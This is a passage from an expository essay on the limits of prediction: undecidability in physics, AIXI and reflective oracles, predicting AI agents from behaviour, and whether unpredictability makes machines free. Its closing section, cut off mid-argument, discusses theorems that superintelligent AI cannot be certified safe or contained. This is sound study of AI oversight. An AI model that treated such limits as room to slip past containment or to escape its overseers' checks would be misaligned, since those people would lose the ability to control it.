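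The particle's position serves as the tape. Suppose that the squares to the left of the machine's scanner contain 2 and 7, reading outwards, and that the scanned square and those to its right contain 3, 1 and 4. Two coordinates can record all this as x = 0.27 and y = 0.314. To move the scanner one square to the right, the forces have to do two things:

1. Multiply y by 10 and drop the whole number, which leaves y = 0.14.
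2. Put the dropped 3 at the front of x, which makes x = (0.27 + 3)/10 = 0.327.

The forces write a symbol by changing the first digit of y before the shift. The region the particle is in represents the machine's state, and one region represents "stopped". The particle eventually enters that region if and only if the Turing machine halts. No algorithm can determine whether this will happen for every starting position, even given the exact position and laws.

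A real particle could not do this for long. The hundredth square of the tape is stored in the hundredth decimal place, where the slightest vibration would destroy it. Bekenstein's bound also rules out an unlimited tape in a limited space. Moore's result therefore applies to idealised systems, for which it rules out a perfect general method of prediction. It does not prevent the prediction of an actual machine.

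Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar limit in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*. The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next level up. Physicists often want to know this gap, which largely determines how the material behaves when very cold. No algorithm can take a description of the forces between particles and decide in every case whether the material has a gap. In the proof, the forces encode a Turing machine, and whether there is a gap depends on whether that machine halts.

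*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) extends this to infinite chains of particles. If the encoded machine halts, the gap is zero, and if it runs for ever, some lowest-energy state has a gap of at least 4 in the model's units. An algorithm can compute upper limits that approach the true gap, but no algorithm can compute lower limits that do so. If the gap is known to be either zero or at least 1, an algorithm can therefore confirm that it is zero, because an upper limit will eventually drop below 1.

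These theorems concern infinitely large materials. A computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of a finite block. But no general rule can give the size of block from which physicists could infer the infinite material's gap, since such a rule would solve the halting problem. Like the halting theorem, the spectral gap theorem is a worst-case result, and physicists know the gap of many materials. The theorem does not imply that the Yang–Mills mass gap problem, which concerns the strong nuclear force, has no solution.

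### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a limit that people often confuse with undecidability. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by working through its steps. The motion of a comet under the Sun's gravity alone is reducible, because we can use a formula to calculate the comet's position centuries ahead without calculating its positions in between.

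Wolfram's standard example of an irreducible process is Rule 30, which produces black and white cells one row at a time. A cell copies its left neighbour's colour from the previous row if the cell and its right neighbour were both white in that row. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule generates a very irregular pattern, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing it.

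Irreducibility means that answering a question takes a lot of computation, but it does not make the question undecidable. Anyone can find the colour of a cell in the millionth row of Rule 30 by calculating a million rows. But the question "Will this pattern ever appear?" has no time limit, and for some cellular automata no algorithm can answer it in every case.

Where it applies, irreducibility already limits machines, but only by making prediction take more computation. A computer ten times as fast as the process can still predict it by running a copy. A machine may also find shortcuts if it doesn't need every detail. For example, Google DeepMind's model produces a 15-day weather forecast in less than a minute without following each gust of wind.

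### Quantum randomness

A photon that reaches a half-silvered mirror has an even chance of passing through or bouncing off. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the earlier state of the universe determines which it will do, so even an external predictor with perfect knowledge of that state would be wrong half the time. Other interpretations, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic, but they don't improve predictions in practice.

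This limit already applies to single events, but large numbers of them remain predictable, as with the lump of radioactive metal. If a million photons hit the half-silvered mirror, the number that pass through will almost always be within 1,500 of half a million. Engineers design digital chips so that individual quantum events rarely change a bit. Programs usually get random numbers from a deterministic formula, and anyone who knows the formula and its starting number can reproduce them exactly. A designer who wants a machine that nobody can predict in detail can have it get random numbers from the mirror instead.

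## What an artificial agent can predict about itself and other agents

A program that uses no random numbers can still be hard to predict, even for someone who has its complete code and input. Agents need such predictions when their best action depends on what other agents will do, or on what they themselves will do later. Lloyd (2013) used the halting theorem in *A Turing test for free will* to show that no method can predict every possible decision-maker.

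### Predicting every decision-maker

Lloyd assumes that anything that makes decisions obeys physical laws that a computer could in principle simulate. A Turing machine can then represent the way it decides, whether it is a phone's operating system or a dog that must fight or flee. Give each decision-maker a number d and each yes-or-no question a number k, and let

$$f(d,k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \text{ answers "yes" to } k \\ 0 & \text{if } d \text{ answers "no"} \\ F & \text{if } d \text{ never decides} \end{cases}$$

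An algorithm that calculated f for every d and k would solve the halting problem, because it would determine whether each machine stops. So no algorithm can predict every decision of every decision-maker, or determine in general which decisions are predictable. An algorithm that is allowed to make mistakes or answer "I don't know" will do so in some share of cases, though better algorithms can reduce that share.

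Real decisions usually have deadlines. Suppose that each decision-maker has at most T steps, where T depends on the length of its description and of the question, and that silence counts as "no". Now f is computable, because a predictor can run the decision-maker for T steps and see what happens. But a general method can't always beat the deadline:

1. Suppose some method calculates f(d, k) within the time limit for every d and k.
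2. Build a decision-maker that takes a number k, uses the method to find how decision-maker k answers question k, and gives the opposite answer. Its answer is g(k) = 1 − f(k, k).
3. This new decision-maker also keeps to the time limit, so it has a number of its own, n.
4. Its answer to question n is f(n, n), because it is decision-maker n, and also 1 − f(n, n), because of how it works. That is a contradiction.

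Step 3 leaves out the time needed to copy k and reverse the answer. When that time is counted, the argument shows that a general method must sometimes use nearly all of the allowed time or exceed it, which hardly weakens the result.

Lloyd goes further and says that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decision-maker did. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which is a worst-case result about general methods. If a program counts to a billion and then answers "yes" to every question, anyone who reads its text can predict the answer long before it finishes. Similarly, Lloyd for years studied the menu of a Santa Fe restaurant at length before ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew what he would order. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a fast computer can run a copy of a slower machine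 and finish first.

He also concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This is true of a program that predicts itself by running a complete copy, since the copy needs at least as many steps as the original. But a program may have a quicker way to predict its own behavior. For example, a spam filter with the rule "block every message from this address" can report in advance that it will block the next message from that address.

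### Why AIXI cannot model itself

The best-known theoretical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It has unlimited computing power and works like this:

1. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, including worlds with chance events.
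2. It gives each world a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in binary digits of the world's shortest description. Ten digits mean a weight of about one in a thousand, and 20 digits about one in a million.
3. After each observation, it increases the weight of the worlds that made the observation likely and reduces the weight of the others.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the worlds by weight.

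AIXI is not computable. Some programs on its list run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify them all. An algorithm can approach AIXI's weighted average from below, but none can always select the action AIXI would. The list contains only worlds that programs can generate, so it leaves out every world that contains an AIXI agent. If two such agents met, neither would have a correct hypothesis about the other, and nothing guarantees that they would learn to predict each other.

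AIXI also treats the world as separate from itself. Its hypotheses describe how the world responds to actions, but not the machinery that selects them. AIXI accounts for its own later actions by calculating which would be best at each later step, not by predicting what a physical machine will do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review of this work, asked whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm. As Hutter defined it, AIXI has no such model.

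A smaller list of hypotheses would make the agent computable, but the list could still leave the agent out. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect for ever". The best reply to any mixture of these has the same form, so each player's list includes what the other actually does. If the list also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that is not on the list. Adding that strategy changes the best reply again, and this process may never end.

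### Oracles that may answer at random

In computation theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that may answer questions no algorithm can. Two agents that both use an oracle for the halting problem could predict ordinary Turing machines, but not each other, because the oracle doesn't cover machines that consult it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a type of oracle that can answer questions about the machines that use it.

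A program M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and it outputs 0 or 1. The oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" and follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Now let M be a contrapredictive device. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle returns "yes", so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than one half, the first rule would make q equal to 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than one half, the second rule would make q equal to 0, and M would always output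 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, which the third rule allows. M therefore outputs 1 half the time.

Other programs can find this probability by querying the oracle at different thresholds. For M, the oracle always answers "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.6, and each further query can halve the remaining range. M can narrow the range in the same way, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly one half. The box that reacts to a published probability can make every forecast wrong because it receives an exact number, whereas a program at the threshold receives only a random answer.

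The oracle provides a correct probability for M's output, which is the most anyone could publish as a prediction of a contrapredictive device. It doesn't make M's individual outputs predictable. Its answers are independent of one another, so an onlooker who asks the same question as M may get a different answer, and a prediction based on that answer will be right only half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists with a fixed-point theorem, much as economists did for public forecasts. They then use it to build agents. Suppose an agent values the expected result of action 1 at 0.8 and of action 0 at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

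$$\frac{1 + 0.8 - 0.4}{2} = 0.7$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. The answer "yes" means that action 1 is better. The agent never has to calculate the two values itself, which matters because they may depend on other agents that are consulting the oracle about it.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs that tried to predict each other by running each other's code would never finish. Two agents with a reflective oracle each play heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

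However, no algorithm can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could use it to calculate the probability of each oracle answer about the program's own output to within one third, and then do the opposite of the more likely answer. Because the program uses no randomness, its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, which the program would then make false.

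An algorithm can still approximate a reflective oracle in the limit, as Leike and colleagues showed. At each stage, their algorithm considers one more question, runs the programs for one more step and makes its provisional answers more precise. It goes back whenever it finds an inconsistency. Nobody can tell how close the answers are to the oracle's at any stage. The halting problem allows the same kind of approximation. An algorithm can print "runs for ever" at once and change it to "stops" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, but no general method can determine whether the current answer is the last.

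However, reflective oracles don't solve the halting problem. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any value from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle assigns the remaining 0.2 to the two outputs, so its answers don't reveal that the program might run forever.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to mixtures of its members. This ends the regress that began with tit for tat. The paper also applies the method to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them all, and shows that Self-AIXI's actual behaviour can be among the possibilities it considers.

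Their proofs require all players to use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can lead to different equilibria, so players with different oracles might each expect the wrong equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for players in the real world. It is easier to accept for a single agent that predicts itself, which can use one oracle for everything.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

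The hypotheses in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are complete "universes" that include the agent's own actions, unlike AIXI's hypotheses. The agent's beliefs are weights on these universes. It updates the weights after every observation and every action it takes, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose the agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that may be a copy of it. Its weights imply a 45% chance that both cooperate, a 45% chance that both defect, and a 5% chance of each mixed result. It gets 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates.

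The agent assigns a 50% probability to the other program cooperating. The probability is 0.45/0.50 = 90% given that the agent itself cooperates, and 10% given that the agent defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on average, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent that did not treat its own choice as evidence would use 50% in both cases, value cooperation at 1.5 points and defection at 3, and defect.

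Philosophers dispute which agent is right, because cooperating does not cause the other program to cooperate. Both agents can accept the same probabilities and still disagree about how to use them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also gives a reason to expect such correlations. A universe with two similar agents starts with a higher weight than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same description can serve for both agents, which makes the whole description shorter.

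The main theorem about prediction assumes that the agent gives a nonzero probability to the actual universe, including its own behaviour. With probability one, the probabilities it assigns to its future actions and observations then approach the true ones as its experience grows. To calculate a best action, the agent must also give every finite sequence of actions and observations a nonzero probability. Otherwise, it could not work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take.

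The first assumption is very demanding, since the actual universe contains an agent that uses these same weights. A further theorem shows that a suitable predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, exists. It covers every computable universe, as well as universes whose agents use the inductor. No computer could run the inductor exactly. If one could, some computable universe could also run it and always produce whichever symbol the inductor assigned a lower probability, so the inductor would never learn to predict that universe.

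The theorem also covers only the history that actually unfolds. An agent that always cooperates may come to predict its own cooperation perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had defected.

### When a machine learns prediction from others

AI developers often build an agent from a model trained to predict people's behaviour. The agent takes whatever action the model predicts for a successful person. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can misjudge its own future actions even if the model predicts its training data as well as possible.

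Their example is a game of three rounds in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random:

- Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those play two more, so one player in eight wins this way.
- Half of them start with a heart, and half of those win, so one player in four wins this way.

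Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. An agent that imitates winners will also start with a heart two thirds of the time. It would be certain to win if it started with a diamond, because it would then always play two more diamonds. Its first choice relies on a prediction of how random players continue, but it no longer plays randomly.

Retraining the model on the agent's own games corrects this. The share of games that start with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads towards the best strategy, and observed the improvement in small neural networks. Developers already train many language models on their own outputs, which may reduce the problem.

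Treating one's own actions as evidence can also go wrong. Suppose a model learns from a trader whose private information makes every trade profitable, because he buys only before prices rise and sells only before they fall. An agent that copies the trader without the information has to guess, but the model still predicts a profit after each guess because it treats a purchase as evidence that the buyer knew the price would rise. The agent's choice in the prisoner's dilemma was evidence about the other program, but this agent's trades are not evidence about prices, because it chooses them without the trader's information.

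### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

People who use an AI system often know only what it has done so far. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much this reveals about its decisions in a new setting. They make assumptions that favour the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
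- The observer can measure this utility.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the original setting.
- The observer has enough data to know those probabilities too.

In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. All 40 do well on treatment A, but only 20 would do well on treatment B. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Treatment A may seem like the obvious choice.

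But the other 60 patients have never had healthy blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment if they did. With the second drug, A might help 40 to 100 patients, and B 20 to 80. The AI's model could therefore predict that A would help up to 80 more patients than B, or up to 40 fewer. Both extremes fit everything the AI has done, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

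In general, with two treatments, the lowest value that the agent's model could give to A's lead is

$$P_A(\text{healthy pressure and good result}) + P_B(\text{healthy pressure and bad result}) - 1$$

Each probability is for the original setting, with everyone on the treatment shown. The agent must choose A if A's lowest possible lead over B is greater than zero. Here that lead is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Suppose instead that 90 patients in 100 already had healthy blood pressure, and that all of them did well on A and none on B. The lowest possible lead would then be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the observer could rule out B. Behaviour is thus a good guide when the new setting resembles cases that were already common.

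Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact for changes of this kind, where the observer knows which variable will have which value. No other analysis of the same data could narrow the limits, but observing the agent in several settings can. If the agent knows that something has changed but neither it nor the observer knows how, the agent's past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

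Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the medical AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong, with a total error of up to 0.1, A's lead could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.88. The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the one the hospital measures. If at least 90% of the results the hospital counts as good are also good by the AI's standard, the calculated limits become −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, the data cannot be used to predict the AI's choice.

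### Too little computing or too little data

A hospital that had the medical AI's program could give it the records of patients on the second drug and see which treatment it chose, without knowing the AI's model of blood pressure. The uncertainty in this example comes from missing data, and no amount of computing would remove it, because different models fit the same past behaviour equally well.

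Lloyd's theorem is about a predictor that already has the agent's program and the question the agent must decide, so more data would not help. More computing power is enough to predict the agent's decisions only if they have a deadline.

AIXI has difficulty predicting other AIXI agents because the right hypothesis is not on its list, and no observation can add it. The repair requires an oracle that no computer can fully replace. The card-playing agent had a much more ordinary problem. It was wrong about itself because its data described other players, and data from some of its own games was enough to start correcting the error.

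For an AI program that somebody can copy and test, missing data will often be the more immediate problem. The hospital can find out what the program does with any record it thinks to try, provided the test reproduces everything the program will receive in use, including any random numbers. It can't try records nobody has thought of, and checking a program for every possible input is again subject to the limits on general methods.

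## Whether being unpredictable makes a machine autonomous

If neither a machine nor anyone else can know what it will decide until it decides, its decisions may seem to belong to it. The argument runs:

1. A machine cannot predict its own decisions.
2. Nobody else can always predict them sooner than the machine makes them.
3. Therefore, its decisions are its own.

Lloyd's theorem rules out only a general method that predicts every decision-maker in time, so it does not establish either premise for any particular machine. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that a decision nobody can foresee belongs to whatever makes it. Theorems about prediction cannot establish that, because they concern only what someone can know.

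Four cases help to test this premise and its rivals:

- a random number generator that takes its bits from photons hitting a half-silvered mirror
- a contrapredictive switch, like the box with the red and green lights
- the weather
- a reliably honest woman who has found a wallet, and whose friends know that she will return it

Unpredictability is a poor test of autonomy in these cases. Nobody can predict the generator's next bit, any prediction fed to the switch will be wrong, and nobody can forecast next year's weather day by day. The woman is the easiest to predict, yet she is the only one who has reasons for what she does. Rummens and Cuypers make the same point with the example of someone who will help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. A correct prediction of that help does not make it less free if the prediction fits the person's character and reasons.

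### Why randomness is not enough

Some physicists hoped that quantum mechanics would rescue free will by making decisions unpredictable in principle. In 1928 Arthur Eddington wrote that physics no longer required determinism, and that science was therefore withdrawing its "moral opposition to free will". His book led the young Turing to look into the question. Arthur Compton described how an amplifier could make tiny quantum events large enough to influence a brain. According to Lloyd, both men later retreated, because chance does not make a decision anyone's own, any more than tossing a coin does.

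Too much chance would actually undermine a decision. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, count something as an agent only if it can build a model of the world, use the model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone has to choose between walking to campus and taking the bus. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, so walking is worth −5 in rain and +5 in dry weather. With an 80% chance of rain, the expected value of walking is

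$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3$$

An agent that values the bus at 0 takes it when the chance of rain is high enough to make walking worth less than that. If the chance of rain falls to 10%, walking is worth +4 and the agent walks. Someone who left the choice to a random number generator would walk half the time whatever the forecast. Adlam and colleagues allow an agent's choices to be partly but not entirely random. Anyone who knows such an agent's model and values can often work out what it will do, so agency of this kind tends to make behaviour more predictable.

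They also argue that no purely quantum system could be an agent in this sense. It would need a copy of its model for each action it compared, and quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

### Four questions for a decision-maker

Lloyd thinks his theorem explains only why people feel free even if the world is deterministic, since in general they cannot know what they will decide before working through the decision. Those who think free will is compatible with determinism can take this as support for one of free will's central features, while others can take it as an explanation of why people have the illusion of free will.

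He also proposes a "Turing test for free will". In Turing's original test, a human questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. In this one, the person or machine answers four questions privately:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
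4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe that they have free will. A thermostat is a decider, but it fails the test because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks the operating system of a computer or phone might pass, though he does not infer that it is conscious. It decides which programs run and how much memory each one gets, and it has to include itself in these calculations. Given enough memory, it could simulate any other computer, and it gets the results of its own scheduling only by running the algorithms.

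But passing the test is poor evidence that an operating system believes anything about its own freedom. None of the four questions is about belief, and a program can allocate memory without having any view on whether it is free. Lloyd also admits that someone could wire a trivial machine to answer "yes, yes, yes, no". He replies that cheats only hurt themselves. That reply is reasonable for a test meant to satisfy whoever takes it, but it leaves the result useless to anyone else.

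The last question is also ambiguous. The honest woman can predict that she will return the wallet, though she can't predict every decision she will make. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, so he must mean every decision. But then the question about prediction never distinguishes between candidates, because he thinks everyone who truthfully answers yes to the other three must answer no to it. The generator, the switch and the weather fail because they cannot model themselves, and their unpredictability makes no difference.

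### Whether a prediction has to contain the agent

Wolfram had traced the apparent freedom of the will to computational irreducibility. The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a related objection, that a will can appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, take this objection seriously and look for something closer to actual freedom.

Krumm and Müller imagine John, a cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The evening before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain in perfect detail and locked the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen next. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John a correct prediction. If it finishes later, they can still open the safe and show him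 that the computer derived the same omelette from the previous evening's data. Krumm and Müller argue that John is equally free or unfree in both cases, so the speed of the prediction cannot matter to his freedom.

In their view, John's claim to be the source of the decision depends on whether the calculation included something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. If the computer found the answer by an unrelated shortcut, John may reasonably worry that his thoughts had nothing to do with it. But perhaps every successful calculation has to reproduce those thoughts. Then, if John is the pattern of thoughts and not the matter in his flat, he is the source of the decision even inside the safe.

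Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood and conjecture that it is typical. A universal computer can reproduce the output of any program, and they suspect that for most programs it can do so only by simulating them step by step. A standard textbook design does work this way. They could not prove that every universal machine does, or even define the claim satisfactorily, for several reasons:

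- Some programs are wasteful. One might compute an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once, so the conjecture cannot cover every program.
- To check for a simulation, someone needs a rule for reading John's states from the computer's memory, and the rule itself may do all the work. Take a machine that only counts its own steps. A rule could read the number 50, run John's program for 50 steps and report the result, and the counter would then qualify as a simulation of John. Allowing only fast rules does not prevent this.
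- A universal machine could simulate John faithfully but encrypt nearly everything it was not using at that moment. No simple rule could then find him in its memory, although he would be there.

Their last suggestion is that similar states of John should correspond to similar states of the computer, but they have no rigorous definition of "similar".

Even if someone proved the conjecture, being the source of an action would not amount to self-government. Most programs would count as the source of their actions, presumably including ones that calculate payrolls. The weather would probably count as the source of its storms, if nobody could reproduce them exactly without simulating them in full. The switch would qualify trivially because its whole computation is a single step, while the generator falls outside the definition because no computation reproduces its bits.

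The honest woman is a hard case because her friends predict her correctly without simulating her brain. Krumm and Müller could reply that her friends do represent the relevant part of her, which is her honesty. That seems right, but then the decision is hers because of the reason behind it, and step-by-step simulation is irrelevant.

### Independence and the power to reject a prediction

Wolpert's condition that two devices be distinguishable means that neither's setup restricts the other's. *Physical limits of inference* explains that otherwise, the setup of one partly controls the setup of the other. The condition looks a little like freedom, and it is tempting to say that a device has free will if no other device restricts its setup.

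That label would be misleading, because the condition concerns how someone prepares a device, not how the device reaches its conclusion. The weather and the generator meet the condition relative to anyone who cannot influence them. The switch defeats the prediction it receives, but it does not meet the condition relative to a predictor whose own setup determines which prediction that is. If a friend could arrange which wallets the honest woman found, she would no longer be independent of that friend in this sense, though she could still keep or return each one.

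Rummens and Cuypers suggest a kind of control that they call take-it-or-leave-it control. A person who hears what she is predicted to do can consider other facts and then either go along with the prediction or do the opposite. She might reject it because the predictor wants to manipulate her. Or she might learn that it rests on some biological or social mechanism, and conclude that a preference she had thought of as her own is not. They conjecture that this control is an essential part of free agency, and that people can have it even in a deterministic universe.

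This handles the four cases well. The generator does not respond to predictions at all, the weather barely does, and the switch can only do the opposite of what is predicted. The honest woman will happily do what her friends predict. But if she learns that a thief is counting on her to hand the wallet to the first person who claims it, she has a reason not to.

But a very simple machine can satisfy the formal condition. Suppose the switch has a second input, which is 1 if the predictor intends manipulation and 0 otherwise. The box flashes the predicted colour when this input is 0 and the other colour when it is 1. A single logic gate can do this. Rummens and Cuypers have a richer case in mind, in which a person reassesses her own preferences and reasons. But then the reassessment makes her free, and a prediction is only one of many things that might prompt it.

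### Agency, alternatives and control

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, leaves prediction out of the definition altogether. Something has free will, on his account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. Without them it would not have acted as it did, and with them it would do the same in similar circumstances.

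A deterministic program can have alternatives in this sense, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a travel-booking program comparing a train with a flight can be in any of a thousand detailed states, 600 of which lead to the train and 400 to the flight. The exact state determines the choice, but the description "comparing a train with a flight" is compatible with either one. List argues that this less detailed level is the right one for explaining an agent's choices. The weather also has alternatives of this kind, since "low pressure over Oslo" is compatible with both rain and dry weather, so the requirement of intentional agency has to exclude the weather.

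An agent can be predictable and still be able to act otherwise. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants, as his friends expect, but he could order wine. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Luther acted freely even though he had no alternative. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, but could not take it without abandoning his values. In the same way, the honest woman could keep the wallet, but only by abandoning hers.

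To judge whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we can explain its behaviour clearly better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. Thermostats and chess programs fail this test because a mechanical rule explains them just as well, and the same is true of the generator and the switch. More complex AI systems may pass. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons in language models that encode places and times. This suggests that the models represent the world somewhat as beliefs do. He leaves open whether any current system has free will, and thinks a system could have it without being conscious or morally responsible.

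This criterion partly depends on how hard a system is to explain in other ways. Any deterministic program, however complex, follows a rule that takes each state to the next. List rules out the chess program because it can feasibly be explained by such a rule, and he would count a system as an agent more readily if it could not. Complexity, which also makes systems hard to predict, therefore still plays a part. List responds that a good explanation is evidence of agency and does not define it, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Complexity alone is also not enough, since attributing goals to the weather does not explain it better.

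The table lists which cases would count as free under each account. For Lloyd's test, "yes" means only that the candidate would probably believe itself free.

| Account | Random number generator | Contrapredictive switch | Weather | Honest woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability alone | Yes | Yes, if it receives the prediction | Yes, far enough ahead | No |
| Lloyd's test | No | No | No | Yes, if the last question covers every decision |
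| Sourcehood (Krumm and Müller) | Does not apply | Yes, trivially | Probably | Unclear |
| Independent setup | Yes | Not in relation to a predictor that controls its input | Yes | Depends on who controls her situation |
| Take-it-or-leave-it control (Rummens and Cuypers) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Three conditions (List) | No | No | No | Yes |

The accounts that distinguish the woman do so by her ability to model herself, respond to what she learns or act on reasons, not by how hard she is to predict.

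### Whose aims a machine pursues

Several of the philosophers List cites deny that present machines are free. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that free will requires special internal states that only humans, and perhaps superhuman beings, have. This claim is hard to assess without knowing what those states do. Sven Nyholm made a stronger objection in 2018, arguing that robots do not act independently of people. Humans start, supervise and manage what the robots do, so he thinks it is more accurate to say that people and robots collaborate.

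List replies that a system can be an agent while it is working and lie dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. This deals with the complaint that machines lack initiative, and software agents now work for hours on a single instruction. But the example doesn't show that the drone has aims of its own, because watching the coast is still someone else's aim.

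A human sentry has orders too, but can ask whether they are justified and refuse them, like the nurse who would not carry out a harmful order. The origin of an agent's aims can't settle whether it governs itself, since people get many of their aims from their parents. Its ability to examine its aims and change or reject them for reasons seems more important. Adlam and colleagues point out that influential theories of free will emphasise such abilities, including Harry Frankfurt's, which stresses reflection on one's own motives. List's conditions do not require such reflection, so the drone could have free will by his standard without governing itself.

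### Operational autonomy and self-government

Operational autonomy does not require unpredictability. A driverless train that follows the same timetable every day runs without step-by-step direction, and its operators can leave it alone partly because they know what it will do. If a fault made it brake at random, it would be less predictable but no more autonomous, and someone would probably have to supervise it.

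Unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-government. An honest woman can govern herself and be easy to predict, while a truly random number generator is impossible to predict and has no aims. Wolpert's and Lloyd's theorems do not rule out a self-governing machine. Whether a machine governs itself depends on whether it acts on reasons and can revise its aims in light of them. People can test this by giving the machine new reasons and seeing whether its behaviour changes appropriately. The test works only if they can say beforehand what an appropriate change would be, so a machine that was unpredictable in every respect would give nobody grounds to think that it governed itself.

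## Whether anyone can certify that a machine will never do harm

Someone with a machine's complete program and unlimited time to study it may still be unable to establish that the machine will never do harm. Several theorems support this, nearly all of them derived from the halting problem. They assume an exact definition of harm, such as executing one particular instruction, so the difficulty does not come from vagueness about what harm is. The theorems rule out a method that judges every program correctly. Some conclusions researchers have drawn about particular machines do not follow from that alone.

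### A program that does harm only if a calculation ends

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine whose program R receives data D about the state of the world and then acts on the world. Containing the machine requires a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running R on D will harm humans, and a function Control(R, D) that blocks the run if it will and allows it otherwise.

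To show that no algorithm can perform the first task in every case, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine T and any input I, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

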